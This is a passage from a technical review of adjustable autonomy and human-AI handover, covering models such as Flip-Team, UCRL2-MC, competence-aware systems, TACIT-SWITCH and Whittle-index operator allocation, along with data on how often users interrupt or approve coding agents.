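Banik and Hovakimyan tested Flip-Team on a simulated four-rotor drone that had to descend to a target height in 30 steps of 0.1 seconds each. The simulated human corrected errors quickly at a high cost, while the agent corrected them slowly at a low cost. The switching costs were the square of the current error multiplied by 0.3 for the human and 0.2 for the agent, so the critical value of p was 0.6. The researchers set p to 0.3 for the first nine steps, 0.7 during the main descent and 0.4 for the last eight steps. They averaged the results over 1,000 simulated flights.

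| Strategy | Total cost | Average number of switches | Time under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip-Team | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |
| Human always in control | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
| Agent always in control | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Human takes over when the error is large | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |

Flip-Team's cost was 6% lower than the human's alone and 11% lower than the agent's alone. The paper's conclusion gives 35% and 47%, which its results contradict. Banik and Hovakimyan attribute the last strategy's poor result to unnecessary switches, but it switched only about half as often as Flip-Team. The timing of its switches may matter more, since the strategy calls in the human when the error is large, which makes switching add the most cost.

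The policy they describe also doesn't quite fit the model. The human tries to override the agent from the start of the flight, when p is 0.3, but by the cost table an override can't be the best choice unless p is at least 0.6. An agreed handover would have had a lower cost, so the best possible policy may have a cost below 40.5.

A second simulation, in the companion paper, required a car to stay in the centre of its lane. Flip-Team reduced an upper bound on the cost by 19% compared with leaving the agent in control, but by only about 1% compared with leaving the human in control. Nearly all of the benefit came from having the human drive. Neither simulation involved a real person.

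### What does p stand for?

The companion paper defines p as the chance that an attempt to take over succeeds. An attempt might fail because the controls respond slowly or the system blocks it. The quadrotor paper defines p as the chance that the human chooses to step in at all, which depends on attention and trust. Both papers use the same equations, but the second definition doesn't fit them well. A human who never tries to take over makes no effort to switch, so the extra cost should be p(h − S) instead of h − pS. An override would then be better than doing nothing whenever S is above h, however small p is. With both switching costs at 1 and p at 0.2, an override would be best for S between 1 and 2.25, whereas in the original equations it is never best.

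In *Flip Co-op*, Banik and Hovakimyan suggest a third meaning, that p falls below 1 because the human and the agent want different things. That is hard to reconcile with a model that gives both the same costs, so they also describe a version in which p is always 1 and each side has its own costs. To avoid solving two linked problems, they look for a potential function, a single score that changes by exactly as much as one side's own cost whenever only that side changes its action. At the lowest score, neither side can do better by changing its action alone.

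This can work when the human and the agent disagree about how much effort a switch takes. It doesn't work for the most important disagreement, which is over who would do the job better, or by how much. When the human is in control, the paper's conditions for an exact potential function can hold only if both sides have the same value for S.

### How often do people step in?

Banik and Hovakimyan leave measuring p with real operators to future work. They suggest estimating it as the share of steps at which the human took over, among those where the agent was in control and had not asked to hand over. Coding agents, which users can normally stop at any time, now provide this kind of data on a large scale.

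In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, interrupted it in about 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. A turn is the work the agent does between one user message and the next. The more experienced users also let it run without approving each action in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users, so their interruptions don't seem to come from lower trust. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action in advance, while experienced ones let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

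In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) found a similar rate in public records that open-source programmers had agreed to share. Users interrupted Claude Code in 4.5% of turns, and the rate was stable over time. In 45.7% of turns, they let the agent finish and then corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. Interruptions may be rare partly because half of all turns lasted less than about 20 seconds, which left little time to step in.

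An objection after the agent has finished is closer to RIAACT's disputed decision than to Flip-Team's override. The rate also happens to be close to RIAACT's assumption that the two sides disagree half of the time. But a decision about code can usually wait while people argue, unlike a decision about a fire.

The interruption rate covers all turns, most of which give the user no reason to take over. A rate of 5% therefore does not mean that p, the chance that the user steps in when a takeover is needed, is 0.05. If 10 turns in 100 need a takeover and the user steps in on five of them, the interruption rate is 5% but p is 0.5. If the same five interruptions all came in turns that were going well, p would be zero. Researchers would need to know which turns called for a takeover to tell these cases apart.

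Users' reasons for interrupting agents show that this problem occurs in practice. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude itself classified, 32% were to supply missing technical information or corrections, and 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also took control for reasons other than a mistake. In 7% of interruptions they already had enough help to continue alone, and in another 7% they wanted to do the next step themselves.

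The two studies differ on how often the agent asks for help. Anthropic reports that Claude Code stops to ask a question more often than people interrupt it, especially on complex tasks. Baumann and colleagues found the reverse, with the agent asking questions in only about 3% of turns. The programmers they studied are early adopters who chose to publish their sessions, so they may not be typical. In Flip-Team's terms, the difference matters because an agent that rarely asks makes the team depend on overrides, which work well only if p is high.

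Asking doesn't help much either if the user agrees to everything. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of these requests are probably for safe, routine commands, but Anthropic also sees a sign that approval can become a habit. If a user approves bad commands as readily as good ones, asking delays the team without improving on the agent's own decision.

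## Can an agent learn when to hand over?

The models described so far need numbers for how fast people reply, how good their decisions are and how the situation will change. Friday's designers set most of these by hand. An agent could learn these numbers instead, but it only sees the results of the choices it makes.

Suppose a user takes 20 minutes to reply on average, but the agent's estimate is an hour. In the earlier example with exponential wait costs, an agent with that estimate decides at once. It never asks, so it never finds out that its estimate is wrong, and it loses 1.07 on every decision. An agent whose estimate is too low, say five minutes, will correct it, because it will ask, wait almost 25 minutes and soon have evidence that replies are slower. A learning agent therefore has to explore, which means sometimes making a choice that looks worse in order to get information.

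### Two layers

Balazadeh, De and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Switch Among Agents in a Team*, studied teams in which one member at a time controls a system such as a car. At every step, a switching policy picks who acts next, based on the current state and who had control before. The total cost has three parts:

- **The environment cost** is the harm an action does, such as hitting another car.
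- **The control cost** applies to every step that a given member is in control. A designer can raise it for the human to make the car drive itself more often.
- **The switching cost** applies whenever control changes hands, because taking over demands attention.

The method has to learn how each team member acts in each state and how each action changes the state. It doesn't learn how much effort a switch takes, because the designer sets all three costs.

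These two unknowns form the two layers of the model. In the switching layer, the policy puts somebody in control, and that member takes an action with some probability. In the action layer, the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the old state and the action. If x had control before and y takes it next, the lowest expected cost from state s onwards is

v(s, x) = min over y of [ C(y) + K(x, y) + Σ p_y(a | s) ( c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′, y) ) ].

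C is the control cost, K the switching cost and c the environment cost. The outer sum runs over the actions that y might take, and the inner one over the states that might follow. If all the probabilities are known, a program can solve this by working backwards from the last step, as in any MDP with a fixed end.

The switching cost stops control from changing hands for small gains. Suppose human control costs 0.2 a step and each switch costs 0.1, both values from the experiments. If a human driver reduces the environment cost by 0.25 a step in heavy traffic, the net gain is 0.05 a step. Switching to the human and back costs 0.2, so handing over is worthwhile only if the traffic lasts more than four steps.

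Keeping the layers apart lets the program reuse what it learns. In an invented example, a car is blocking the lane ahead. Going straight leads to a collision half the time, and moving left leads to one 10% of the time. Driver 1 moves left in 80% of such cases, so the chance of a collision is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 18%. A learner that records only this overall figure has learned nothing about driver 2. A learner with two layers already has the collision risk of each action, and has to learn only how often driver 2 moves left. If driver 2 does so 30% of the time, the chance of a collision is 38%.

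### Learning by optimism

The learning algorithm, UCRL2-MC, runs in episodes of fixed length. Before each episode, it counts how often each member took each action in each state, and how often each action led to each new state. It uses these counts to estimate the probabilities, each with a margin of error that shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of observations. It then chooses the switching policy that would have the lowest cost if every probability were as favourable as its margin allows.

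This optimism makes the program explore by giving the human more chances while the human's error rate is uncertain. Suppose the machine's expected cost in some state is reliably 3. A mistake costs 10, and the human has made four mistakes in ten tries, for an estimated cost of 4. If the margin allows the true error rate to be as low as 20%, the optimistic cost is 2, so the program gives the human control. After 100 tries with the same error rate, the margin is about a third as wide and the optimistic cost is about 3.4, so the program uses the machine.

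The standard measure for such a learner is regret, the extra cost it incurs while learning compared with the best switching policy. Some regret is unavoidable, so the aim is for total regret to grow more slowly than the number of steps, which makes the average regret per step fall towards zero. Balazadeh and colleagues proved that, with high probability, total regret grows no faster than roughly the square root of the number of steps. After 100 times as many steps, the bound on total regret is about ten times as large, and the bound on average regret is about a tenth as large.

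Regret measures how much worse a policy does than the best way to use the available team. If both drivers are bad in fog, a policy with no regret will still have accidents in fog.

### Does the structure help?

UCRL2, a well-known general-purpose learner, could solve the same problem by treating "put this member in control" as an ordinary action. Suppose there are n states, m actions, k members in each team and N teams in similar environments, with L steps to an episode and T steps for each team. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds on total regret are

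UCRL2: N L n √(kT)

UCRL2-MC: L n √(mNT) + N L √(mnkT).

The first term for UCRL2-MC reflects learning about the world, and it grows only with the square root of N because the teams pool their observations. The second term reflects learning about the members, which each team has to do separately.

The ratio between the bounds shows when this matters. The driving experiment had about 1,875 states, three actions and two drivers in each team.

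| Number of teams | Bound for UCRL2-MC divided by bound for UCRL2 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 |
| 10 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.16 |

With one team, the special-purpose method has no advantage, and its bound is slightly worse. The bounds are upper limits that omit constants, so the ratios are only a guide to actual performance, but the experiments followed the same pattern.

In those experiments, a simulated car drove along a three-lane road for ten steps at a time. The penalty for entering a cell was 2 if it held grass, 4 for a stone and 10 for another car. The machine driver had trained on roads without cars, and the simulated human made noisy estimates of what lay ahead, so the machine was better on empty roads and the human was better in traffic. Over 20,000 episodes, UCRL2-MC learned to rely on the machine when traffic was light and to switch to the human as it grew heavier. Its regret flattened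 out, while the regret of either driver alone rose steadily. UCRL2 did about as well as UCRL2-MC.

The difference appeared with ten teams, each with a human of different skill, where UCRL2-MC had significantly lower regret over 5,000 episodes. It also did clearly better with 100 teams on RiverSwim, a standard test in which a swimmer has to keep heading upstream. Balazadeh and colleagues also found an advantage within a single team that had many members, because every member's actions add to the same knowledge of the environment. UCRL2-MC did worse relative to UCRL2 as the number of possible actions grew.

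The method therefore suits a car maker with many customers better than one person with one assistant. A single simulated pair needed thousands of episodes, and few people would put up with that much experimenting. The model also leaves out much of what made Friday's problem hard. It assumes that whoever the policy picks acts at once, that nobody can seize control, and that people drive no differently just after taking over. The theory can allow for a change in driving after a switch, but only by estimating each person's behaviour separately for that period, which takes more data.

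### Learning from approval and override

A person can also teach an agent directly, by allowing or stopping what it wants to do. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, built this into an MDP whose actions have two parts, what to do and how independently to do it. Their main example has four levels of autonomy:

| Level | How the agent acts | What it can learn from |
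|---|---|---|
| 0: none | The human does the task | No signal |
| 1: verified | The agent asks before acting | Approval or disapproval |
| 2: supervised | The agent acts while a human watches | An override, or no reaction |
| 3: unsupervised | The agent acts alone | No signal |

The agent estimates the probability of each signal for every state and action, then plans for the lowest total cost, including the human's effort. In an invented example, a delivery robot reaches a door that a human can open at a cost of 5. Asking permission to open it costs 1, plus another 5 if the human says no and opens the door instead. Trying the door under supervision costs 0.5, plus 8 if the human has to rush in and take over. Suppose the human is as likely to approve a request as to let a supervised attempt continue, so that one probability describes both. The robot should fetch the human when this probability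 is below 20%, ask when it is between 20% and about 83%, and try the door under supervision when it is higher.

The robot also has a list of the levels allowed in each situation. It must get a human's permission before gathering evidence about a level that is not on the list, a rule that Basich and colleagues call gated exploration. It can try only the levels next to its current one, and it is more likely to try those with a lower estimated cost. This is much more cautious than UCRL2-MC, which puts an untested driver in control because there is little data about them.

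Basich and colleagues proved that the agent will eventually settle on the cheapest level for every state and action, under four conditions:

- The human answers the same question the same way nearly every time.
- The probabilities of the human's responses eventually stop changing.
- The agent keeps meeting every combination of state and action.
- A chain of permitted levels leads from where the agent starts to the best level.

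The last condition fails if, for example, a human would trust a robot to open a door alone but refuses to stand and watch it. The robot then can't get from level 1 to level 3.

The second condition allows for a human who is learning too. People may override a new robot often at first and less often later, but the early signals do no lasting harm if the robot's abilities stay fixed. A software update that changes those abilities would restart the process.

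The first condition depends partly on what the robot can perceive. Some robots can push doors open but not pull them. If such a robot can't tell push doors from pull doors, its supervisor's sensible answers will look random to it. It will still settle on a level, but probably a low one, and it will keep asking about doors it could have opened.

"Competence" in this method therefore depends on the human as well as the agent. An overcautious supervisor holds back a capable robot. A supervisor who has stopped paying attention is more dangerous, because the robot counts the lack of reaction as evidence that overrides are rare.

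### How much feedback did it take?

In one test, a simulated robot delivered packages across a campus. It had to learn which crossings it could use alone and what the door colours meant in each building. The table shows how it divided its actions when it repeated the same delivery.

| Who acted, and how | Episode 0 | Episode 25 | Episode 100 | Episode 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The human did it | 12.5% | 25.0% | 18.2% | 12.5% |
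| The robot asked first | 45.8% | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| The robot acted under supervision | 0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| The robot acted alone | 41.7% | 12.5% | 81.8% | 87.5% |

By episode 150, after about 275 signals from the human, the robot was using the best level in almost all the states its route could lead to. Across the whole campus, it did so in only about 90% of states, because it had stopped visiting most places. When the deliveries were random, it used the best level in about 95% of states across the campus by episode 150 and nearly 100% by episode 450, with about 375 signals in total.

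In another test, a simulated car had to pass an obstacle by driving into the oncoming lane. It reached nearly 90% with fewer than 60 signals. These tests needed few enough signals for a person to supply, and Basich and colleagues point out that the signals come from help the human would give anyway. They left trials with people on a real vehicle for later.

The car's final policy was to pass the obstacle entirely unsupervised, so it no longer received feedback. That is efficient if the car has learned correctly and nothing changes. If the supervisor later grew more cautious, perhaps after an accident elsewhere, the car could not find out.

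### A manager outside the team

Both methods so far decide at every step who should be in control. In *Optimizing Delegation in Collaborative Human-AI Hybrid Teams*, Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2024) instead trained a separate manager that steps in only when the team breaks a rule, such as driving too fast or too close to another car. The manager then picks who drives next, and may pick the same driver again. It doesn't see what either driver does between interventions. Its reward comes at the end of the trip and depends on whether the car arrived and how often the team broke each rule.

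This approach needs far less information than UCRL2-MC, which has to record every action. But the manager acts only after something has gone wrong. Rules with a safety margin reduce this problem, since getting too close to another car gives a warning before a collision.

Fuchs and colleagues tested the manager at a simulated crossroads, with drivers whose vision suffered from fog, darkness, distraction or faulty image recognition. When one driver was clearly better, the manager learned to rely on that driver. When the two were closer in ability, the team performed up to 1.87 times as well as its best member alone. This ratio can make a modest result look large, because an improvement from 30% to 56% gives about the same ratio as one from 50% to 94%.

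### Handing over to a stronger model

An agent can hand control to another agent instead of a person. A large language model is more capable than a small one but costs more to run, so a company might start every task with the small model and switch to the large one only when necessary. In *TACIT-SWITCH*, Lei and Huang (2026) trained a program to decide when to switch. The program can switch only once per task, and the large model then keeps control until the end.

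The main difficulty is the training data. We can't tell from a record of the cheap model failing whether the strong model could have rescued the task at step 5 or step 10, and testing every possible handover would require many expensive runs. Lei and Huang ran each model once from the start of every training task. When the cheap model failed and the strong one succeeded, another AI model, the teacher, read both records and marked the range of steps in which a handover looked necessary and still useful.

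In their larger study, 1,000 household tasks from ALFWorld, a text-based test for agents, gave these results:

| Cheap model | Strong model | Tasks | What the program learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Succeeds | 444 | The right moment lies within the teacher's range |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | 183 | The cheap model finished before it needed rescue |
| Fails | Fails | 351 | The strong model may not help with tasks like this |
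| Succeeds | Fails | 22 | The strong model may not help with tasks like this |

The teacher gives a range because it often can't tell one step from the next. Statisticians call such data interval-censored. For example, a doctor who finds a disease at one check-up but not at the one before knows only that it began sometime between the two.

### The threshold

While the cheap model works, the program adds up signs of trouble, such as repeated actions, invalid actions, uncertainty about the next action and a lack of progress. The running total at step t is the risk, R(t). Unlike the fading memories in Hawkes-PPO, it never falls. The score for handing over is

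q(t) = π × F(R(t)).

Here π is the estimated chance that the strong model would succeed if it did the whole task. F is the estimated chance, given that the strong model would succeed, that the risk has passed the point at which a handover is due. The program hands over when q reaches a threshold, α. Lei and Huang chose α on separate tasks to give the most successes within a fixed budget.

Suppose π is 0.8 and the risk grows by 0.25 a step. F follows a log-normal curve with a spread of 0.5 and reaches one half when the risk is 2. With a threshold of 0.2, the score is 0.14 after five steps and 0.23 after six, so the program hands over after the sixth. If π were 0.15, the score could never reach 0.2. The cheap model would keep the task however badly it was going, because paying for the strong model would probably waste money.

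### What the timing is worth

Lei and Huang tested the program on 274 ALFWorld tasks with two Qwen models, one with 9 billion parameters and one with 27 billion. They counted each call to the small model as 2.25 units and each call to the large one as 6.75.

| Policy | Tasks solved | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap model alone | 48 | 99 |
| Strong model takes single actions, then returns control | 110 | 177 |
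| Decide after four actions whether to restart with the strong model | 115 | 190 |
| Always hand over after 16 actions | 137 | 181 |
| TACIT-SWITCH | 159 | 183 |
| Strong model alone | 163 | 208 |

The program solved almost as many tasks as the strong model alone and cost 12% less. It handed over in 254 tasks, typically after about eight actions. Handing over led to success in 113 tasks that the cheap model would have failed, and to failure in two that it would have solved.

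The fairest comparison for the adaptive policy is with the fixed handover after 16 actions, because both let the strong model build on work already done. The adaptive policy, which chooses when to hand over, solved 22 more tasks at about the same cost, a gain of 8 percentage points (95% interval 3 to 13). Some of the signals were missing from those runs. In a repeat with complete signals, its lead shrank to 12 tasks (153 against 141) and it cost 8% more, so extra spending may explain part of the lead.

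On 67 data-analysis tasks from another test, DABench, the program solved 49, while three other ways of sharing work between the models each solved 45 at higher cost. The four-task difference could easily be due to chance.

The exact handover step seems to matter less than the training method might suggest. For 75 tasks that the cheap model had failed, Lei and Huang started the strong model at the step the teacher recommended and at steps on either side. It solved 52 at the recommended step, 56 when it started three actions earlier and 47 when it started three actions later. A simpler statistical model trained on the same labels did about as well, and it did no worse when it learned from single recommended steps instead of ranges. The results are therefore good evidence for watching how the task is going, but not for using this particular formula or for training on ranges instead of single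 steps.

The training labels are also noisy, because they depend on one run of the strong model. When it tried 100 training tasks three times each with some randomness, its results varied on 26 of them. When it took over after 16 actions, it also solved 12 of 65 tasks that both models had failed when run from the start. The training method had treated tasks like these as hopeless.

### Does control need to come back?

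Friday had to take control back because its user might never reply. A strong language model always answers, so an agent that hands control to one doesn't have this reason to take it back. A single handover can be enough, as it was in the strategy model for people who were certain to reply promptly.

Cost is a separate reason to return control to the cheap model, because each step by the strong model costs 4.5 units more. If a task has 30 steps left and only the first five are hard, returning control after those five would save 25 × 4.5 = 112.5 units, more than half the average cost of a task, provided the cheap model can finish the rest.

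In ALFWorld, the cheap model solved only 48 of 274 tasks alone, and when it failed, it tended to get stuck in a loop. In one task, it had to put a clean ladle on a table, but it kept picking the ladle up and putting it down without washing it. The strong model took over after nine actions and finished in six more. Returning control to the cheap model during those six actions would have saved very little and risked another loop.

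The policy that returned control after every action solved far fewer tasks, but this doesn't show that a permanent handover is better, because the policy also used different signals to decide when to call for help. Nobody tested a policy that let the strong model work for several steps and then returned control if the task was going well. Lei and Huang acknowledge that their program can't use brief help of this kind. A permanent handover is reasonable when the cheap model is weak and little work remains, but it is probably wasteful for long tasks with a few hard parts.

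How much a handover saves also depends on how resource use is measured. The strong model has to read the history before it can continue. TACIT-SWITCH made cheaper calls than the policy that might restart after four actions, but it used 2.5% more text when Lei and Huang weighted the text by the size of the model reading or writing it.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

When a simulated car crashes, it starts again in the next episode. UCRL2-MC relies on this reset because it learns about a driver by letting that driver make mistakes. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, examined what an agent can learn when some states are traps, which permanently reduce what it can achieve.

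No agent can learn to avoid traps entirely by itself. Suppose action 1 earns a reward of 1 every time, but action 2 leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In another possible world, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in has to try one of the actions, and in one of the two worlds that action traps it in the state with 0 reward.

An advisor solves the problem. Suppose the agent knows that the advisor never enters traps. If it delegates the first choice once and sees the advisor take action 1, it learns that action 1 is safe and doesn't need to delegate that choice again.

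Kosoy's algorithm extends this idea to any finite list of hypotheses about the world and the advisor. It picks a hypothesis at random, with likelier ones picked more often, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. It takes an action itself only if the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis still on the list. Otherwise, it delegates, then uses what the advisor did to update its probabilities. It drops any hypothesis that becomes unlikely enough, which leaves a small risk of dropping the true one.

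The advisor must never take an action that leads to a trap, and in every state it must have at least some minimum chance, ε, of taking an action that is best in the long run. The second condition is weak, because with an ε of 0.01 the advisor could choose badly 99% of the time, as long as its bad choices did no lasting harm. The agent can therefore end up performing far better than its advisor.

In Kosoy's guarantee, making the planning horizon 16 times as long halves the bound on the agent's average loss per step and only doubles the bound on the number of delegations. Over a long enough horizon, the agent does almost as well as possible and needs help with only a tiny share of its decisions.

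The horizon may have to be very long. The bound also depends on the number of hypotheses, and the horizon needed to make it informative grows with at least the sixth power of that number. If we set the unspecified constant in the bound to 1, ten hypotheses require a horizon of more than a million steps, and 100 require more than a trillion. The algorithm may do much better than its bound, but the theorem is evidence only that safe learning is possible in principle, not that it is practical. The designer also has to fix the horizon in advance, because the algorithm's settings depend on it.

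### Matching a mentor

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, did not use the list of hypotheses. In their model, an agent faces a situation at each step and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The payoff is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe at that step. The agent's objective is to maximize the product of these probabilities, which is its chance of getting through every step without a catastrophe.

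The chance of avoiding catastrophe over a whole run is the product of the chances at each step. An agent with a 99.9% chance at each step has an excellent average, but only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. An ordinary regret bound requires only that the average loss shrink towards zero, so it can allow an almost certain disaster. Plaut and colleagues instead required the total loss to shrink to zero.

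They first proved that this is impossible in general. Even if the mentor can avoid catastrophe with certainty, in the worst case the agent either keeps asking at a constant rate or almost certainly causes a catastrophe. The mentor's rule might change from one small group of situations to the next, so the agent would have to ask about each group or guess.

They then proved that success is possible under further assumptions. As the number of steps grows, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps at which it asks falls to zero. The assumptions are these:

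- **The mentor follows a fixed rule.** The rule doesn't have to be the best one.
- **Lessons carry over between similar situations.** If two situations are a distance x apart, using the mentor's action from one in the other raises the risk by at most a constant times x.
- **The mentor's rule comes from a known class that an agent could learn if mistakes did no lasting harm.** This limits how complicated the rule can be.

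The third assumption has two versions. In the first, an opponent can choose every situation, and the class must be simple enough that the opponent could force only a limited number of mistakes. Even the rule "brake if the car ahead is closer than some distance" fails this test, because the opponent can always pick a distance inside the range where the agent is still unsure, however narrow that range becomes. The second version requires some randomness in the situations, so that few of them fall in a very narrow range, and the braking rule then qualifies.

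The agent learns only from what the mentor does, without ever finding out how risky its own actions were. This makes sense when the first clear evidence of a bad action would be a catastrophe.

| | Kosoy | Plaut and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for the agent | The best possible policy | The mentor's own record |
| What the mentor must do | Never enter a trap, and sometimes take a best action | Follow a fixed, learnable rule |
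| What the agent knows at the start | A finite list of possible worlds and advisors | The class of rules the mentor might follow |
| Effect of actions on later situations | Counts in full | Not part of the comparison |

The last row shows a significant limit of the second guarantee, which compares the agent and the mentor only in situations the agent actually met. A driver who keeps ending up on icy roads that a careful mentor would not have taken can still have no regret, provided the driver never has a crash that the mentor would have avoided in the same situation.

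The second guarantee is also only as good as the mentor. If a mentor approves dangerous commands out of habit, an agent that matches the mentor perfectly will run them too. Kosoy's agent would do worse, because it would treat the mentor's willingness to take an action as proof that the action is safe.

In both models, the agent can ask at any moment and get an immediate answer. A delivery robot that can stop safely at a door and wait comes close to this. But a car that meets something unfamiliar at speed has to act before anyone answers, and neither theorem covers what it does in the meantime.

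## What changes when many agents share one person?

Friday's MDP covered one meeting at a time, so it ignored how requests to the same user slow each other down. Scerri and colleagues also noted that it did not account for how long an agent should wait given what the other agents will do.

### Asking as if alone

Suppose one supervisor takes exactly five minutes to answer each request, and several agents each send one request at the same moment. As before, the supervisor's decision is worth 10, an agent's own is worth 4, and a wait of t minutes subtracts e^(0.1t) − 1 from that value. Each agent plans as if it had the supervisor to itself and replies took five minutes on average, so it waits up to 24.8 minutes before deciding alone.

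The supervisor answers the first four agents after 5, 10, 15 and 20 minutes. After subtracting the penalty for waiting, those answers are worth 9.35, 8.28, 6.52 and 3.61. Every other agent stops waiting after 24.8 minutes and ends with a value of −7.

| Number of agents | Average value if all of them ask | Average value if at most three ask and the rest decide at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.35 | 9.35 |
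| 3 | 8.05 | 8.05 |
| 5 | 4.15 | 6.43 |
| 6 | 2.29 | 6.03 |
| 10 | −1.42 | 5.22 |

With six agents, the team would do better if nobody ever asked, even though each agent's plan would be right if it were alone.

Showing each agent its place in the queue would fix this example, because the fourth agent could see that a 20-minute wait isn't worthwhile. But each request could still harm later ones by delaying them. Suppose an agent has a minor question, where the supervisor's decision is worth 5 and the agent's own is worth 4. Asking takes five minutes and gains 0.35. A minute later, a second agent asks a question where the supervisor's decision is worth 10. The second agent now waits nine minutes instead of five, which loses 0.81. The first agent was right to ask by its own calculation, but the team is worse off because the delay lost more than the first agent gained.

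### Waiting because others wait

The other gap appears when several agents delay the same activity. Scerri and colleagues gave two examples. If one Friday will probably delay a meeting anyway, another can wait for that delay and avoid asking its own user. If a Friday is about to take control back but knows another will keep waiting, it may as well keep waiting too.

Suppose two users are missing, each replies after five minutes on average, and the meeting can't start until both decisions are made. The team incurs a single penalty for waiting, however many agents are waiting. If neither user has replied, the two agents should wait up to 31.8 minutes instead of 24.8, because each extra minute brings two chances of a better decision for the same penalty. Once either user replies, the other agent's limit drops back to 24.8 minutes.

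The agents also have to coordinate when they stop waiting. After 31.8 minutes, neither can start the meeting by stopping alone, so each may keep waiting because the other does.

### The cost of planning together

One MDP for the whole team would cover both gaps, but even for three meetings it could have 22 billion states.

That assumes every agent knows everything the others know. If each sees only its own user or surroundings, the problem becomes a decentralized POMDP, in which agents share one reward but act on separate observations. Wu, Zilberstein and Jennings studied such teams in *Multi-Agent Planning with High-Level Human Guidance*, where a human operator gives commands such as "push the large box". Planning for these teams is NEXP-hard, so no method can solve every case in time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. The paper reports that the best exact methods could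 solve standard test problems only over very short horizons.

In the earlier example, one agent had 729 two-step plans. Two agents would have 531,441 pairs of plans, and with three steps they would have about 4 × 10²⁹. Because there are so many, Wu and colleagues keep only a few plans at each step, the ones that do best in a sample of likely situations, and give up the guarantee of finding the best plan.

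### Travelling agents and locks

*Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination* (Scerri, Sycara and Tambe, 2004) applied transfer-of-control strategies to many drones and a few people. In many teams, a fixed protocol settles questions such as which drone takes which job, so there is no separate decision to hand to anybody. The paper made each coordination task an explicit role, like any other job in the team, so that an agent can reason about whether a person's input would help with that task.

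A mobile software agent carries the role's transfer-of-control strategy around the group. It can ask one person for an answer, move on if none comes, and finally decide by itself, so a slow reply doesn't stall the drones. The paper describes its drone results as initial. They are stronger evidence that the design can run than that it shares people's time well. Two mobile agents can still reach the same person at once, and each strategy works well only if it accurately estimates how busy that person will be.

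*Adjusting the Autonomy of Collections of Agents in Multiagent Systems* (Cheng, Micacchi and Cohen, 2005) directly addresses the clash between agents with two designs. In one, agents normally act alone, but an agent that encounters an unexpected event it can't resolve asks for its autonomy to be adjusted. A central coordinator then temporarily revokes the autonomy of other agents so that they can deal with the event. Cheng and colleagues recommend this design for settings where late responses are undesirable but not disastrous.

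In the other design, each agent decides when to hand over a decision, and a locking mechanism coordinates their choices. The agents also track how much each person has been bothered and can ask someone else. The penalty for bothering a user therefore depends on what the whole team is doing. But a lock alone favours whichever agent asks first, so the agent with the minor question could still delay the one with the important question.

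### A price for the operator's time

Sharing a person well requires a way to compare requests. *Scalable Operator Allocation for Multi-Robot Assistance* (Dahiya, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2021) provides one for a fleet of delivery robots with fewer operators than robots. Each robot works through a list of tasks, and if it gets stuck, it stays stuck until an operator helps. Operators can also steer a working robot, which changes its chances of finishing the task or getting stuck.

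This is a restless bandit, a set of separate processes of which only a few can receive attention at each step, while the rest keep changing. A robot with seven tasks has 15 states, so ten robots have about 577 billion joint states. Dahiya and colleagues avoid the joint model by charging each robot an imaginary price, λ, for every step of help. They then solve a small MDP for each robot alone:

Q_λ(x, a) = C(x, a) + λa + γ Σ P(x′ | x, a) V_λ(x′).

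Here a is 1 if the robot gets help and 0 if it doesn't, C is the cost of the step, and V_λ(x′) is the lowest expected cost from the next state on. The discount factor, γ, makes later costs count for less. The Whittle index of a state is the lowest price at which the robot does at least as well without help in that state. At every step, the operators go to the robots with the highest positive indices.

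As an invented example, suppose a working robot has a cost of 2 per step, a stuck one has a cost of 4, and γ is 0.9. If a robot is stuck on its last task and help would finish the task with probability p at each step, its index is 36p, which is 18 if p is 50% and 1.8 if p is 5%.

Another robot is still working on its final task. Alone, it has a 40% chance of finishing at each step and a 30% chance of getting stuck. With help, it has a 70% chance of finishing, whether or not it is stuck, and cannot get stuck. Its index while working is about 2.3. An operator should therefore help the stuck robot with an index of 18 first, then the working robot, and then the stuck robot that help would hardly ever free. A rule that always sends operators to stuck robots first would wrongly put that last robot ahead of the working one.

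The index makes sense only if raising the penalty for using help never makes help worthwhile in a state where it wasn't before. Dahiya and colleagues found a quick test for this property that can be run on each robot separately. The test doesn't pass models that lack the property, but it misses many that have it. Of 1,000 random robot models with a γ of 0.99, 940 had the property, and 452 of those passed the test.

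In simulations with up to four robots and two operators, where they could still compute the best policy, the index policy's cost stayed within 13% of the optimum. In larger simulations, it had a lower average cost than three simpler kinds of rule:

- helping the robots whose own expected costs would fall most, with no price on the operator's time
- looking one or two steps ahead and assuming no help after that
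- helping only stuck robots, picked at random if there were too many, which did worst

The index policy was also fast. With nine robots and three operators, choosing whom to help took 1.7 millionths of a second, compared with 0.64 seconds for looking one step ahead and 62 seconds for looking two steps ahead. The indices take longer to calculate, but a program can do that in advance, and adding a robot doesn't change the other robots' indices.

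The method is fast because it treats the robots as independent, apart from their need for operators. No robot ever waits for another, so the method can't help two Fridays that are delaying the same meeting. Operators in the model can switch to a different robot at every step without losing time, so a policy that keeps moving them to the robots with the highest index could do much worse with real people. Dahiya and colleagues tested the method only with simulated operators who were all equally skilled, and they gave the program the operators' success rates.

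### When reviewers fall behind

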